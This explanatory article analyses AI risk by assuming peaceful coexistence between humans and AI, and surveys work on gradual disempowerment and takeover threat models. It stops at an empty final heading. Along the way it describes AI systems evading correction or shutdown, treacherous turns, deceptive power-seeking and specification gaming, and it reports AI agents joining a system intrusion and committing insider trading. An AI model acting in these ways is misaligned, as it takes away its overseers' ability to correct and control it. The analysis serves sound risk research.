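# Assuming peaceful coexistence between humans and AI in order to analyse AI risk

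## What the peaceful baseline is and why analysts use it

The peaceful baseline is the assumption that humans and artificial intelligence (AI) systems live side by side without fighting, sabotaging or deceiving each other. Some analysts start from this assumption and ask what could still go wrong. Most discussion of the dangers of AI instead concerns attacks, in which people deliberately misuse a system or the system turns on the people who run it, as Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues observed in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025).

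In a hypothetical country, some companies consist entirely of AI systems. These AI firms pay their taxes, honour their contracts and injure nobody. They also do everything better and more cheaply than firms with human staff. A furniture maker loses her customers one by one to an AI firm with lower prices, and she has nobody to sue. Her former employees look for work in other trades and find AI firms there too. Twenty years later, the shops are full, the courts work and the citizens still vote. Assuming peaceful coexistence lets analysts examine what those citizens could have lost even though the AI firms obeyed the law.

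Under peaceful coexistence, citizens may have lost their wages, unless they own shares in the AI firms or the state pays them an income. They may also have lost their bargaining power, since a strike does not hurt an employer who does not need the strikers. If nearly all tax revenue comes from AI firms, ministers have more reason to worry about a firm that might move abroad than about angry residents. And if no citizen understands the power grid any longer, a vote to change it is in effect a request to the AI firms. None of this is certain, and the citizens might own the firms and live very well. But all these losses could happen without a crime or a rogue AI.

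### The basic terms

AI risk is the chance that building and using AI systems causes serious harm. The most extreme harm is existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. An AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans, could lead to such a catastrophe. Most accounts describe a takeover as happening quickly. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of slower scenarios, treats a rapid takeover as the conventional picture.

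An AI system has intent alignment if it tries to do what the person or organisation directing it wants. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano set out this definition in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), and it concerns the system's motives, not its knowledge or ability. A system that buys its owner apples, not knowing that the owner prefers oranges, is still aligned. An aligned system may also miss a bad side effect because it knows too little to foresee it. Other writers use "alignment" more broadly; Kulveit and colleagues apply it to economies and states as well as to machines. In Christiano's sense, every AI firm in the imaginary country could be perfectly aligned with its owners, and the furniture maker would still lose her business, because she is not one of the people giving the instructions.

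Humans are disempowered when they lose the ability to steer the economy, the state and their own future, whether or not anyone took it from them. Kulveit and colleagues describe disempowered humans as "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". A takeover disempowers people by definition, but disempowerment might also happen without one, as in the example of the country of law-abiding firms.

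Peace here means that neither side actively resists the other by using force, sabotage, deception or evasion to defeat it. Citizens can still vote, regulate, bargain and refuse to buy, because none of these count as active resistance. Active resistance is different from hostile intent, which is an aim to harm, defeat or take power from someone. The 2026 analysis *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* gives an example of how resistance could arise without hostile intent. A system with a fixed objective may rate any interruption of its work as a worse result, which gives it a reason to avoid being switched off even if it has no wish to harm anyone. Analysts therefore cannot rule out conflict just by assuming that AI has no hostile intent.

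### Why take the attacker out

Suppose every scenario on an analyst's list contains a deceptive AI, mass unemployment and a government that no longer answers to voters, and every scenario ends badly. Because the three factors always appear together, the analyst can't tell which was responsible. The analyst can test this by removing one factor, such as the deceptive AI, and working through the scenario again. If the result is still bad, the deceptive AI was not necessary for it, but if the result is now good, the deception mattered and spending on detecting and containing such systems is worthwhile.

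This is an idealisation, a simplification that the analyst knows to be false and makes on purpose, so as to study one cause apart from others. Physics students ignore air resistance for the same reason. In terms of probability, the overall chance of a bad outcome splits into two products:

Pr(bad) = Pr(peace) × Pr(bad | peace) + Pr(conflict) × Pr(bad | conflict)

The residual risk, Pr(bad | peace), is the probability of a bad outcome given that the peaceful baseline holds. Research on preventing takeover mostly concerns the second product, so if the residual risk is large, even complete success in that research would leave much of the danger. However, estimating the residual risk gives no information about Pr(peace), so a high estimate is no reason to think that peace is likely.

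AI policy analysts were using something like this reasoning before anyone applied it to a whole civilisation. They used to sort the harms of AI into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that some dangers fit neither category, such as the possibility that AI could destabilise nuclear deterrence. Even if a system for tracking an enemy's missile submarines works as intended and the government using it plans no attack, it might still make the other side nervous enough to put its forces on alert. In a later note, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Jess Whittlestone and a collaborator likewise held that the split between accident and misuse "misses a great deal".

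More recent classifications list such harms separately. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as "unintentional" and caused by many agents rather than one. It sketches a pathway, with no attacker, in which capable AI comes into widespread use, displaces people from paid work and leaves them unable to afford what they need to survive. Classifying a harm shows only that it is conceivable. Whether each step would lead to the next depends on economics and politics, and the last step depends especially on who owns the machines and how the state uses its tax revenue.

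### From Butler to Christiano

The idea of a peaceful but unwelcome future with machines is older than the computer. Samuel Butler described one in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter published under the name Cellarius in The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, on 13 June 1863. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life, in which usefulness to humans plays the part that natural selection plays among animals and plants. He expected machines to become the superior race and humans to be to them what horses and dogs are to us. He thought machines would "treat us kindly" because their existence depends on ours, since people would build, feed and repair them and turn dead machines into new ones.

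In this argument, machines treat humans kindly only because they depend on them, and Butler saw that the dependence might end once machines could reproduce by themselves. He thought that day was very remote, but he also noticed that people had an interest in bringing it closer. Kind treatment did not satisfy him either, and the letter ends with a call for "war to the death" against every machine. In his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, he attributes the hope that machines will be kind to other people, who are ready to accept "so dishonourable a future". He was troubled by the loss of rank and independence, which good treatment does not restore. His own comparison supports the worry, since a farmer who depends on sheep has good reason to keep the flock alive but none to let it decide anything.

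*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) analyses Butler's conjecture mathematically, modelling families of AI systems that compete to multiply while relying on human support. In the model, dependence alone does not make AI helpful. If one family uses its resources to help people and the benefits also reach its rivals, that family is at a disadvantage because the rivals gain without using their own resources. Helpfulness survives competition only if the AI still needs human support and people direct that support, such as restoring systems after a breakdown, towards the AI that has helped them. Kindness therefore requires a narrower kind of dependence than the one Butler described.

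Christiano returned to the peaceful route to disaster in *What failure looks like* (2019), which sets aside the stock image of a malicious AI that surprises its makers and overpowers everyone else. The first of the essay's two parts starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are hard to measure, and involves no sudden revolt. For example, it is easier to count reported crimes than to measure how much crime was actually prevented, and easier to track wealth on paper than real control over resources. Trial and error works well on easily measured goals because each attempt produces a score. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so it helps people pursue measurable goals more than the goals they had in mind.

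Christiano then described a gradual decline. People give AI systems proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what they want, and at first they correct the proxies that go wrong. As society grows more complex, these corrections become too hard for human reasoning, so people hand them over to machine learning too, with another measurable target. States that try to slow this down fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano doubted that everyone would ever agree at any one moment that things had gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for some time.

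Christiano's essay comes close to the peaceful baseline but does not quite satisfy it. He presented both parts as what happens if intent alignment fails. In the first part, corporations end up manipulating consumers, capturing regulators and resorting to extortion and theft. The second part is about outright conflict, with systems that seek influence and behave well until a crisis frees them to stop. A strict analyst would have to remove the manipulation and extortion from the first part and see what is left.

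Part of the harm Christiano describes would remain without manipulation or deception. A police force could use AI to cut reported crime by honest means, for instance by concentrating patrols in the districts that report the most, and still neglect the crimes that nobody reports. It is harder to argue that this damage would be permanent. In Christiano's account, human reasoning loses its hold because it has to compete with manipulation and deception that keep improving. Without these, citizens who notice the neglected crimes may be able to change the target. Only the complexity of the system would stand in their way, and the essay does not establish that complexity alone is enough to stop them.

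In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano also argued that if people delegated the world's work to something like 100 billion artificial employees, the delegation would be very hard to reverse. He reasoned that the collective system would be far more powerful than humans and could stop anyone who tried. Such a peace might last only as long as nobody tried to reverse the delegation.

### The post-AGI workshops

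Since 2025, researchers pursuing this line of inquiry have met regularly at workshops on the "post-AGI" period. This is the period after artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across the whole range of mental work. David Duvenaud, a machine-learning professor at the University of Toronto, organised the first workshop with Nora Ammann, Raymond Douglas and Jan Kulveit, according to Schaeffer's (2025) notes from the day, *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*. All four also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. They held the workshop on 14 July 2025 alongside ICML, a large machine-learning conference. In their announcement, *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, they gave its aim as safeguarding human interests once AI surpasses human abilities.

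Two of the speakers disagreed directly, as the Schwartz Reisman Institute reported in *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*. Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist presenting joint work with Dafoe, argued from history that technological competition can push states to reduce protections for their own citizens. Liam Patell of GovAI, a research organisation on AI governance, responded using evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when the successful ones multiply. He found that an outcome that preserves citizens' welfare can be stable under certain conditions, such as when only two states compete. They disagreed about how competition between human governments affects people, and neither argument involves an AI that disobeys.

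Duvenaud said afterwards that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible scenario in which human interests are respected after AGI, and that the best plan still seemed to be to ask AI what to do and hope that property rights held. He wished he had pressed the speakers for more precise hypotheses, even implausible ones. He wanted outsiders to realise that there was "basically no plan or positive vision", and worried that the event might instead make them think experts had the problem under control. A day of mostly short talks to an invited audience is weak evidence that no good outcome exists, but better evidence that people had done little work on the question.

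The second workshop took place in San Diego on 3 December 2025. Its organisers wrote that they were assuming AI will transform the world sooner or later and that people will be able to control or align the most advanced systems. The workshop was about what happens after that, and its programme covered economics, culture and governance.

The second assumption is similar to the peaceful baseline but not identical. Christiano distinguished control from alignment in 2018. Control means coping with an AI that may want something different from its operator, for example by locking it in a very secure box, while alignment means preventing that difference. A controllable AI might therefore try to escape and fail, whereas under the peaceful baseline it does not try. The workshop's assumption also allows people to use obedient AI against one another.

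Participants held the assumption for different reasons. One of the organisers described a productive tension between those who think alignment is easy and want to work on the remaining problems, and those who think it is hard and hope the remaining problems will persuade people to halt AGI. An attendee complained that there had been little specific, technical discussion of economics and politics, mostly because it is nobody's job to think about them. The third workshop, in Berkeley on 23 and 24 May 2026, addressed political economy directly, including what a stable political system would look like if humans were no longer necessary to it.

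In June 2026 Duvenaud was still arguing that AI could displace humans from control "even if alignment basically works", in the words of the show notes to The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM #4* (2026). The same notes put his personal probability of doom at around 80%. That figure is one researcher's judgement of the whole danger, Pr(bad) in the equation above. To work out the residual risk from it, we would also need to know how likely he thinks conflict is and how badly he expects it to end.

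### A tool without a standard name

The peaceful baseline does not describe AI in 2026. Lo and Zhao mention that about 700 AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI took part in an intrusion that year into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Analysts who adopt the baseline ignore such events during the analysis, but have to account for them before drawing conclusions about the real world.

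The phrase is also a description rather than an established term. Readers who search for "coexistence" will mostly find the word used in other senses. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) uses it for a relationship of mutual benefit between humans and machines, which it proposes as a replacement for the ideal of the obedient robot in Isaac Asimov's fiction. For Lo and Zhao, coexistence means that both populations survive. In both works coexistence is a possible outcome, whereas the peaceful baseline assumes it from the start.

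## Stating what peace excludes and what it leaves in

Two analysts may argue about how dangerous AI is when they disagree about the meaning of "peaceful". For example, an AI-run logistics company might move into a small town, buy land at twice the market price, build warehouses and win most of the local electricity at auction. One analyst might call this peaceful because the company hurts nobody and pays for everything. The other might think that a company cannot be at peace with a town whose residents it is driving out.

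### Writing the assumption as clauses

Analysts can avoid this confusion by writing the peaceful baseline as separate clauses, one set for AI systems and one for humans. They can then remove the clauses one at a time.

AI systems:

- do not use force against people
- do not sabotage property, infrastructure or institutions
- do not deceive anyone in order to gain power
- do not evade correction, for example by hiding from the people entitled to retrain, restrict or switch them off

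Humans:

- do not attack AI systems or the machines they run on
- do not use AI as a weapon against other people

The clauses for humans must be consistent with the clauses for AI systems, so switching off an AI system through the proper channels counts as correction, not an attack. Otherwise the human clauses would forbid something that AI systems have agreed not to evade.

The clause on deception excludes only deception aimed at gaining power. It still allows the logistics company's software to exaggerate the flood risk to get a field from the farmer more cheaply, because the motive is money. An analyst who wants to exclude this as well can assume that AI systems never lie, but that assumes more honesty than most human businesses show.

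The clause against using AI as a weapon requires more than peace between humans and AI. A dictator can be at peace with an obedient AI that runs the secret police. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that harmful human use may begin with a system that works exactly as intended. Without this clause, an estimate of the residual risk would mix damage from tyrants and terrorists with damage from ordinary trade.

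The clause against evading correction is the most powerful of the six. If AI systems never evade correction, a legitimate order to stop will work, at least in the technical sense. Anyone who claims that humans lose control under the baseline must therefore explain why nobody gives the order. People might fail to notice the problem or fail to agree on what to do. They might also depend on the system so heavily that stopping it would hurt them more than letting it run.

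None of the clauses concerns how capable AI becomes. According to *Why do we need social singularity?*, accounts of gradual disempowerment assume, openly or tacitly, that AI progress continues without interruption. Analysts should state that assumption separately. If the logistics company's software stopped improving, the company might never outgrow the town.

### What the clauses still allow

The clauses still allow AI systems to compete in markets, buy land and energy, and run more copies of themselves with their owners' permission. AI systems can take over any work people choose to give them. They can also make honest mistakes and cause side effects, and they can do all this much faster than people.

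Side effects can grow even when every report is accurate. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) describes a 2018 study of predictive policing by Ensign and colleagues. When software sends more police to a district, they observe more crime there. The software, which deceives nobody and follows every instruction, learns from these observations and sends more police again. Ensign and colleagues showed that this can become a runaway feedback loop even if the crime that police observe correctly reflects the underlying rate wherever they patrol.

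Copying and speed cause a different problem. Many institutions rely on large-scale action taking time, money or labour. Großmann gives the example of public comments, applications and filings, which AI can make so easy to produce that they overwhelm offices set up to handle what people can write themselves. In the town, a planning office used to ten applications a month might receive a thousand in a day, each of them lawful and well argued. Overwhelming the office is a side effect if the company wants the permits, but sabotage if it wants to paralyse the office. The clerks would see the same applications either way, so an analyst has to decide which case the assumption of peace allows.

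Voluntary delegation also remains possible under peace, and it need not be harmful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* stresses that delegation alone is not disempowerment, since people may keep the right to decide, the ability to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) covers only disempowerment "*imposed* on us by artificial systems we've lost control over", and does not assume that it is always good for humans to keep power. If the town votes to let the company's software run its water supply, that falls outside Carlsmith's concern, at least while the town can still reverse the decision.

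The baseline excludes some forms of misalignment and leaves others in. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sorts the dangers of AI into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, which arise when AI becomes part of larger social, economic and political systems. The clauses remove most misuse but none of the systemic risks. They also exclude a "treacherous turn", in which a system appears aligned during training and reveals other priorities once it is capable enough, because that usually requires deception. They still allow "specification gaming", in which a system follows its instructions literally but defeats their purpose, because a system can do that openly.

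### Amodei's five questions

*The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is a good text to test against the clauses. Amodei published the essay, which is about 20,000 words long, on 26 January 2026 (Kahn, 2026).

Amodei imagines that a country of 50 million people appears somewhere in the world in about 2027. All of them are far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist, and they can take ten mental steps for every one that other people take. He then lists what a national security adviser should worry about:

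1. Autonomy: is the country hostile, or does it share our values, and could it dominate the world militarily?
2. Misuse for destruction: if the country follows instructions like a band of mercenaries, could terrorists use it to cause far more damage than they could alone?
3. Misuse for seizing power: could a dictator or a rogue company that built and controls the country use it to dominate everyone else?
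4. Economic disruption: if the country is no security threat and "simply participates peacefully in the global economy", could it still cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth?
5. Indirect effects: could the new technology and productivity change the world so quickly that they destabilise it?

Amodei's essay sets the threats aside one at a time. He assumes that AI systems will not go rogue when he discusses terrorism, sets aside all the security risks when he turns to the economy, and assumes that people have dealt with all the earlier risks when he considers indirect effects. By the fourth question, he has in effect adopted the peaceful baseline, including the clause against using AI as a weapon.

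"No security threat" is looser than the clauses, since a country that cheated on its customs declarations would be unlikely to worry a national security adviser. The metaphor also obscures who owns the AI systems, because a country trades on its own account, whereas AI systems mostly work for companies that belong to people. The fourth question does not specify who keeps the profits, and much of the economic result depends on that. Amodei concedes that the analogy is also imperfect because the motives of AI systems could range from complete obedience to something strange and alien.

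Some struggles for power remain even without the security threats. Amodei distinguishes between people losing power to AI, to governments that use force or coercion, and to a group so rich that it effectively controls policy. His fourth question sets aside AI takeover and government coercion but still includes control by the very rich. They can gain that control through donations, investments and jobs, without anyone launching an attack.

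The fifth question tests the clause on deception. Amodei worries about harm that comes through "normal business incentives and nominally consensual transactions". He wonders whether powerful AI could invent a religion and convert millions of people, or whether most people could become addicted to interacting with AI. He also imagines someone whose AI watches their every move and tells them what to do and say, giving them a good life but no freedom or pride in it. If the person asked for this service and the AI described it honestly, the arrangement breaks none of the clauses. The religion is harder to judge, because the answer depends on whether the AI misled its converts and whether it gained power over them.

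### Goodwill and indifference

Amodei's first question allows only two possibilities, that the country is hostile or that it shares our values. An AI that is indifferent to people has no hostile intent, but it doesn't share our values either.

Many writers think most of the danger lies in indifference. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, reported that nearly all careful accounts of superintelligent AI reject the idea of a robot uprising and worry about indifference instead. Humans often harm animals this way. They hunted the sea mink to extinction without setting out to exterminate it, they keep pigs in cramped cages because they like bacon, and they destroy anthills without hesitation to build motorways.

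These comparisons do not carry over directly to the peaceful baseline, because hunters, farmers and road builders all use force on the animals, while AI systems under the baseline never use force on people. AI systems can still outbid people, however. An indifferent AI would then resemble a property buyer who doesn't care who used to live in the house.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues more generally that most of the goals an AI might have would be bad for humans, because humans need very specific conditions to flourish. It compares AI to powerful aliens who are on their way to Earth and may or may not come in peace. Assuming peace only partly answers this argument. If AI systems respect property, they will leave people their houses and savings, but they have less reason to preserve things that nobody owns, such as a mild climate or quiet nights.

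Goodwill and indifference can lead to opposite results in the same town. Suppose its substation can deliver 50 megawatts, and homes and shops use 30 on a winter evening. The logistics company could use 40. A company with goodwill would take the spare 20 and look elsewhere for the rest. An indifferent company would bid for all 40 and leave everyone else with 10. Anyone who concludes from "no hostile intent" alone that the residents will have enough power is tacitly assuming goodwill, while anyone who predicts a shortage is assuming indifference and guessing how the town sells its power.

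A well-meaning AI can also do harm. Eden described one that does not understand how much people value freedom, autonomy and self-expression, and so might conclude that the best thing for humanity would be to put everyone on hallucinogenic drugs. Under the peaceful baseline, it could not force anyone to take them, but it could offer them cheaply and argue for them persuasively. This is close to Amodei's worry about people who become addicted to AI by their own choice.

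### What humans may still do

"Humans do not resist" is ambiguous too. It can mean that people do not attack AI systems, for example by bombing a data centre. It can also mean that they do not oppose AI in any way, including through strikes, boycotts, hostile votes or new regulations. The peaceful baseline uses the first meaning.

Under the broader meaning of peace, the residents may not vote to reserve electricity for homes or refuse to sell their land, so the company gets everything it can pay for. The town's loss of land and electricity then follows from the assumption and has little to do with AI, because a rich human investor would do the same to a town that had no right to respond.

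Under the narrower meaning, the analyst has to argue that voting would fail. Residents might vote to protect their electricity and win. They might not bother to vote, because their parcels arrive within the hour and their taxes are low. Or their votes might count for less each year. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that replace humans with AI to use their growing economic power to shape policy and public opinion, which would bring them still more economic power. The analyst can test each of these possibilities against evidence, but not if they have ruled out voting from the start.

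Amodei clearly uses the narrower meaning, since his peaceful country still has to deal with humans who can tax it. His remedies include progressive taxation, possibly aimed at AI companies, and he warns billionaires that if they oppose a well-designed tax, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob". He also thinks the growing public backlash against AI could be a corrective, although he finds it unfocused.

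Some actions are hard to classify. A compulsory purchase order takes the company's land back by law, with police enforcement if necessary. The order is compatible with the baseline, and the police won't be needed because the company's software does not evade correction. A crowd that blocks the warehouse gates is a harder case. The blockade resembles a strike if the crowd wants a better offer, but it is closer to sabotage if the crowd wants to ruin the company. When a conclusion depends on a case like this, the analyst should work it out under both classifications.

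### A ladder of stronger assumptions

Analysts can also choose how much good behaviour to assume. The table lists five assumptions, from weakest to strongest, and the risks that each step rules out by definition.

| What the analyst assumes about AI systems | Risks that disappear by definition | Examples of risks that remain |
|---|---|---|
| No violence | Armed attack, killing, physical destruction | Fraud, theft, hacking, bribery |
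| Obedience to law | Fraud, theft, insider trading, unlawful subversion of institutions | Lawful harm, lobbying for weaker laws |
| No coordinated power-seeking | A joint takeover by lawful means | Loss of control through many separate decisions |
| Intent alignment with each operator | Systems that pursue aims of their own | Selfish operators, harm to outsiders, honest mistakes |
| Concern for humanity as a whole | Indifference to people outside the deal | Misjudged values, unforeseen effects, sacrifices of the few for the many |

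Each row should include all the rows above it, and the analyst has to say so, because the assumptions do not follow from one another. For example, obeying the law does not rule out killing, since the law allows soldiers to kill, and a system that does exactly what its operator wants will commit fraud if the operator wants it to. The six clauses do not match any single row, because they exclude deceptions that may be legal but don't require AI systems to obey fire regulations.

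An analyst can climb the ladder of assumptions until the harm disappears. The assumption that removes the harm shows which missing property of AI systems would have prevented it. The analyst can apply this method to the logistics company.

If peace excludes only violence, the company will not drive anyone out with robots or cut the town's cables. It can still forge title deeds, break into the auction's computers to read rival bids, and bribe the official who inspects the substation. Residents could lose their land without being paid.

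**Obedience to law** would require the company to pay. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) gives insider trading as an example of what law-abiding AI systems would not do, and notes that some current systems have done it. It also suggests that human laws could limit the speed and scale of AI, giving people a better chance to monitor it and intervene. In the town, such a limit might be a public hearing before each large sale of land.

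How much this helps depends on the law. If it reserves 30 megawatts for homes and shops, the company gets 20. If the auction is open to the highest bidder, the company can get 40. It may also lawfully ask the council to abolish a rule in its way. Landowners who sell at twice the market price do well, but their tenants have to move. After enough sales, the school has too few pupils and closes, and families who wanted to stay try to sell their houses. Großmann emphasises thresholds like this, where one more small change produces a different kind of outcome.

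Assuming no coordinated power-seeking rules out even some legal ways of taking over a town. For example, the logistics company, an AI-run bank and an AI-run power supplier could not agree to fund the same candidates until the council did whatever they wanted. Five delivery firms could still choose the town separately because it is near a motorway, and then each bid against the residents. Kulveit and colleagues argue that there is a substantial risk of disempowerment even without coordinated power-seeking.

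The word "coordinated" is ambiguous here. Amodei points out that AI systems may all derive from a very small number of base models and may therefore go wrong in the same way. Five copies of one model could buy up the same street without communicating. The assumption allows this if coordination requires an agreement, but if similar behaviour is enough, it excludes a good deal of ordinary competition. The word also leaves in a single system that seeks power by itself, so an analyst might delete it and exclude all power-seeking by AI.

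**Intent alignment with each operator.** Until now, the company's software could have had aims that its owner did not share. If it had learned to maximise the number of parcels it handles, it might have bought the park for a sorting hall that nobody needed. Intent alignment rules out such aims, but it may do little for the residents if the owner lives elsewhere and just wants cheap deliveries.

The result also depends on what the software aligns with. Großmann, following Gabriel (2020), distinguishes between a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. Software that follows the owner's instructions keeps buying, but if the owner would hate to empty a town, software that follows the owner's values might stop and ask.

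Großmann also warns against inferring misalignment from a bad outcome. The school's closure does not show that the software failed to follow instructions, so people should set the target in advance and judge the software against it. Otherwise any harm would count as proof of misalignment, and assuming peaceful coexistence would rule out all risks by definition.

The same gap between the operator and everyone else exists among states. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that states seeking more international influence will drive the development of the most powerful AI. In such a race, states that prioritise gathering power tend to gain influence at the expense of those that don't, which could lead to catastrophe even if the AI is aligned. Under the peaceful baseline, the race could not include AI weapons, but states could still compete for land, energy and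 trade.

An AI with **concern for humanity as a whole** takes the residents' losses into account even though they are not its customers. It would probably leave them their 30 megawatts and might build on waste ground instead. But it also considers people outside the town, so if the site would make medicines cheaper for five million people, it might judge that the residents should move. It could then offer each of them generous terms and argue the case honestly and well.

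The AI might also change what the residents want. Großmann calls this "performative target shift", meaning that an AI system's actions influence the preferences and values by which people later judge it. Children who grow up in a town that software runs well may never want a say in running it, and in a survey they would say they were satisfied. Whether this counts as a bad outcome depends on whether the analyst measures satisfaction or the ability to refuse.

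## Choosing the outcome to measure and the claim the result can support

After defining the peaceful baseline, analysts still have to decide what would count as a bad outcome. Suppose that by 2150 AI systems run every farm, factory and ministry on Earth, and nobody has attacked anybody. Ten billion people live in good health on generous allowances and spend their days as they like. They vote on local matters such as parks and school holidays, but no vote could change how the AI systems run the economy, and those systems have started to settle other stars for their own purposes. Whether this outcome is bad depends on what the analyst measures.

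| Outcome | What the analyst asks | The world of 2150 |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Is anyone alive? | Passes |
| Poverty | Can everyone afford food, housing and medicine? | Passes |
| Disempowerment | Could people still change how the economy and the state work? | Fails |
| Small share of the universe | How much matter and energy do humans control? | Fails |
| Loss of purpose | Does anything important still depend on human effort? | Open to dispute |

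Two analysts who both expect peace to lead to this world could therefore put the residual risk close to zero and close to one.

Published definitions disagree in the same way. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, separates extinction and near-extinction from loss of autonomy and loss of control. People lose autonomy when they can no longer make meaningful choices, and they lose control when AI systems govern them, though they may keep a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. The paper counts a loss of autonomy as the destruction of humanity, but not a loss of control alone, so by its definition humanity survives in 2150. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts a permanent loss of influence over civilisation's course as an existential catastrophe, even if people stay alive and prosperous. Nobody can therefore compare Duvenaud's probability of doom with another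 researcher's without knowing what each of them means by doom.

Permanence is hard to measure. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) calls loss of control "strict" only if no later action could enable society to recover from the harm, and "bounded" otherwise. Under the peaceful baseline, AI systems obey a legitimate order to stop, so the people of 2150 are permanently disempowered only if earlier generations signed away the right to give that order, or if stopping the systems would cut off the food supply.

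Even poverty needs a precise definition. If one person in a group of ten earns 991,000 dollars a year and the other nine earn 1,000 each, the average income is 100,000 dollars, but nearly everyone is destitute. Before working out the consequences, an analyst should decide whose condition to measure, what threshold to use and by what date.

### A comfortable life on a sliver of the universe

Vladimir Nesov predicted an outcome much like the world of 2150 in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a LessWrong forum essay that readers were discussing by September 2025. "Baseline" in the title means the outcome he expects by default, not an assumption of peace. He thinks that if current development soon leads to AGI, humanity will probably survive and live well but hold only a tiny part of the resources it could have had.

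Nesov starts from the way humans treat animals. Farmed animals suffer because people extract value from them, and wild species die out when preserving them takes too many resources. A superintelligent AI would have no use for humans, so it would gain nothing by treating them badly, and once it was far stronger than them, it could keep them alive with very few of its resources. Nesov accepts that the AI must also care about humans at least slightly. He compares this to how people would probably not want a civilisation of intelligent octopuses to die out if saving it took almost no resources. AI systems might pick up that much concern from training on human writing.

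People could live as well as the laws of physics permit within their allocation, so the loss is in how small that allocation is. Nesov cites an estimate that about 4 billion galaxies are within reach. If humanity kept one galaxy and AI took the rest, the human share would be about one part in 4 billion. People alive today would not notice, but no human mind could ever grow to match the strongest AI. In the very distant future, as usable matter runs out everywhere, a civilisation that started with less would also have to shrink or end sooner.

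Respect for property does not protect against this loss, because nobody owns the other galaxies and the result depends on who reaches them first. An analyst who measures survival or income would record no loss.

Readers of the essay challenged the assumption that AI would care slightly about humans. One called the balance very fragile, because humans would die out if AI valued them a little less, and AI would share power with them if it valued them a little more. Another repeated an analogy he credited to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI. For an AI that surrounds the sun with solar collectors, leaving enough sunlight for Earth would be like a billionaire giving away a couple of dollars, which billionaires do not give you. Nesov replied that humanity as a whole stands out more than any one stranger, and that there is enough philanthropy in the world to weaken the analogy.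 The prediction depends most on how much AI systems will care about humans, and neither side offered evidence about that.

Nesov also uses an unusual measure of survival. He defines "the future of humanity" as everything that grows out of modern human civilisation, which need not include any biological humans. A reader objected that an AI in a hurry might turn the biosphere into computers. Nesov answered that it could rebuild humanity later from genetic data and internet archives. He acknowledged that converting the biosphere would kill everyone now living, but by his measure humanity would have survived. Such an AI would also break the peaceful baseline, which forbids force.

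### Extinction and the need for intent

RAND, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team asked only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. The team did not count the collapse of society as extinction. It tried to disprove its hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat.

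The team examined nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate heating of the planet. It found that even detonating all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads would probably leave survivors, because people live in too many places. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To cause extinction, an AI would therefore also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The researchers could not rule this out. They worried more about certain industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide. A few hundred million tons, less than the mass of plastic that people produce each year, would make the whole planet uninhabitable.

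On intent, the report is clear. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity with pathogens* (2025) quotes its conclusion that extinction in these scenarios "would not be a plausible outcome unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome". An AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over key physical systems, such as chemical plants
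- the ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection
- the ability to keep running after its human maintainers had died

The peaceful baseline forbids AI systems from acting on such an objective or deceiving people to gain power. A human could have the objective instead, but the baseline also forbids using AI as a weapon. If extinction is the outcome measured and these are the only ways to cause it, the residual risk is close to zero.

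However, RAND's three methods all involve killing people on purpose. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which nobody intends the deaths. Robots become friends and colleagues, win legal rights, and take over nearly all paid work and then politics. Humans become a small minority of both consumers and voters. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food, and most of the remaining people starve or die of other side effects within a few years.

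The scenario does not quite satisfy the peaceful baseline, because some humans protest violently and the machines kill them. Without that episode, the story still ends in famine, for three reasons: people have nothing to trade for food, robots outnumber them at elections, and nobody with money chooses to feed them. The third reason is the least convincing, because Critch and Tsimerman mention that the robots have pledged to give their earnings to charity but do not explain why none of that money buys food.

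The two studies also measure different outcomes. Critch and Tsimerman consider the killing of all or almost all humans, so they would count a world with 800,000 survivors as a catastrophe, but RAND would not count it as extinction. Critch and Tsimerman leave out extinction through falling birth rates, which could also happen in a peaceful world.

In the discussion of *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, another LessWrong post, a critic argued that once humans have permanently lost control, an AI would have billions of years to carry out whatever plan it wanted. Disempowerment and extinction are separate outcomes when measured up to 2100, but over a much longer period, human survival after disempowerment would depend on AI remaining peaceful. The baseline assumes this, but it is not guaranteed in the real world.

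### A world with nothing left to do

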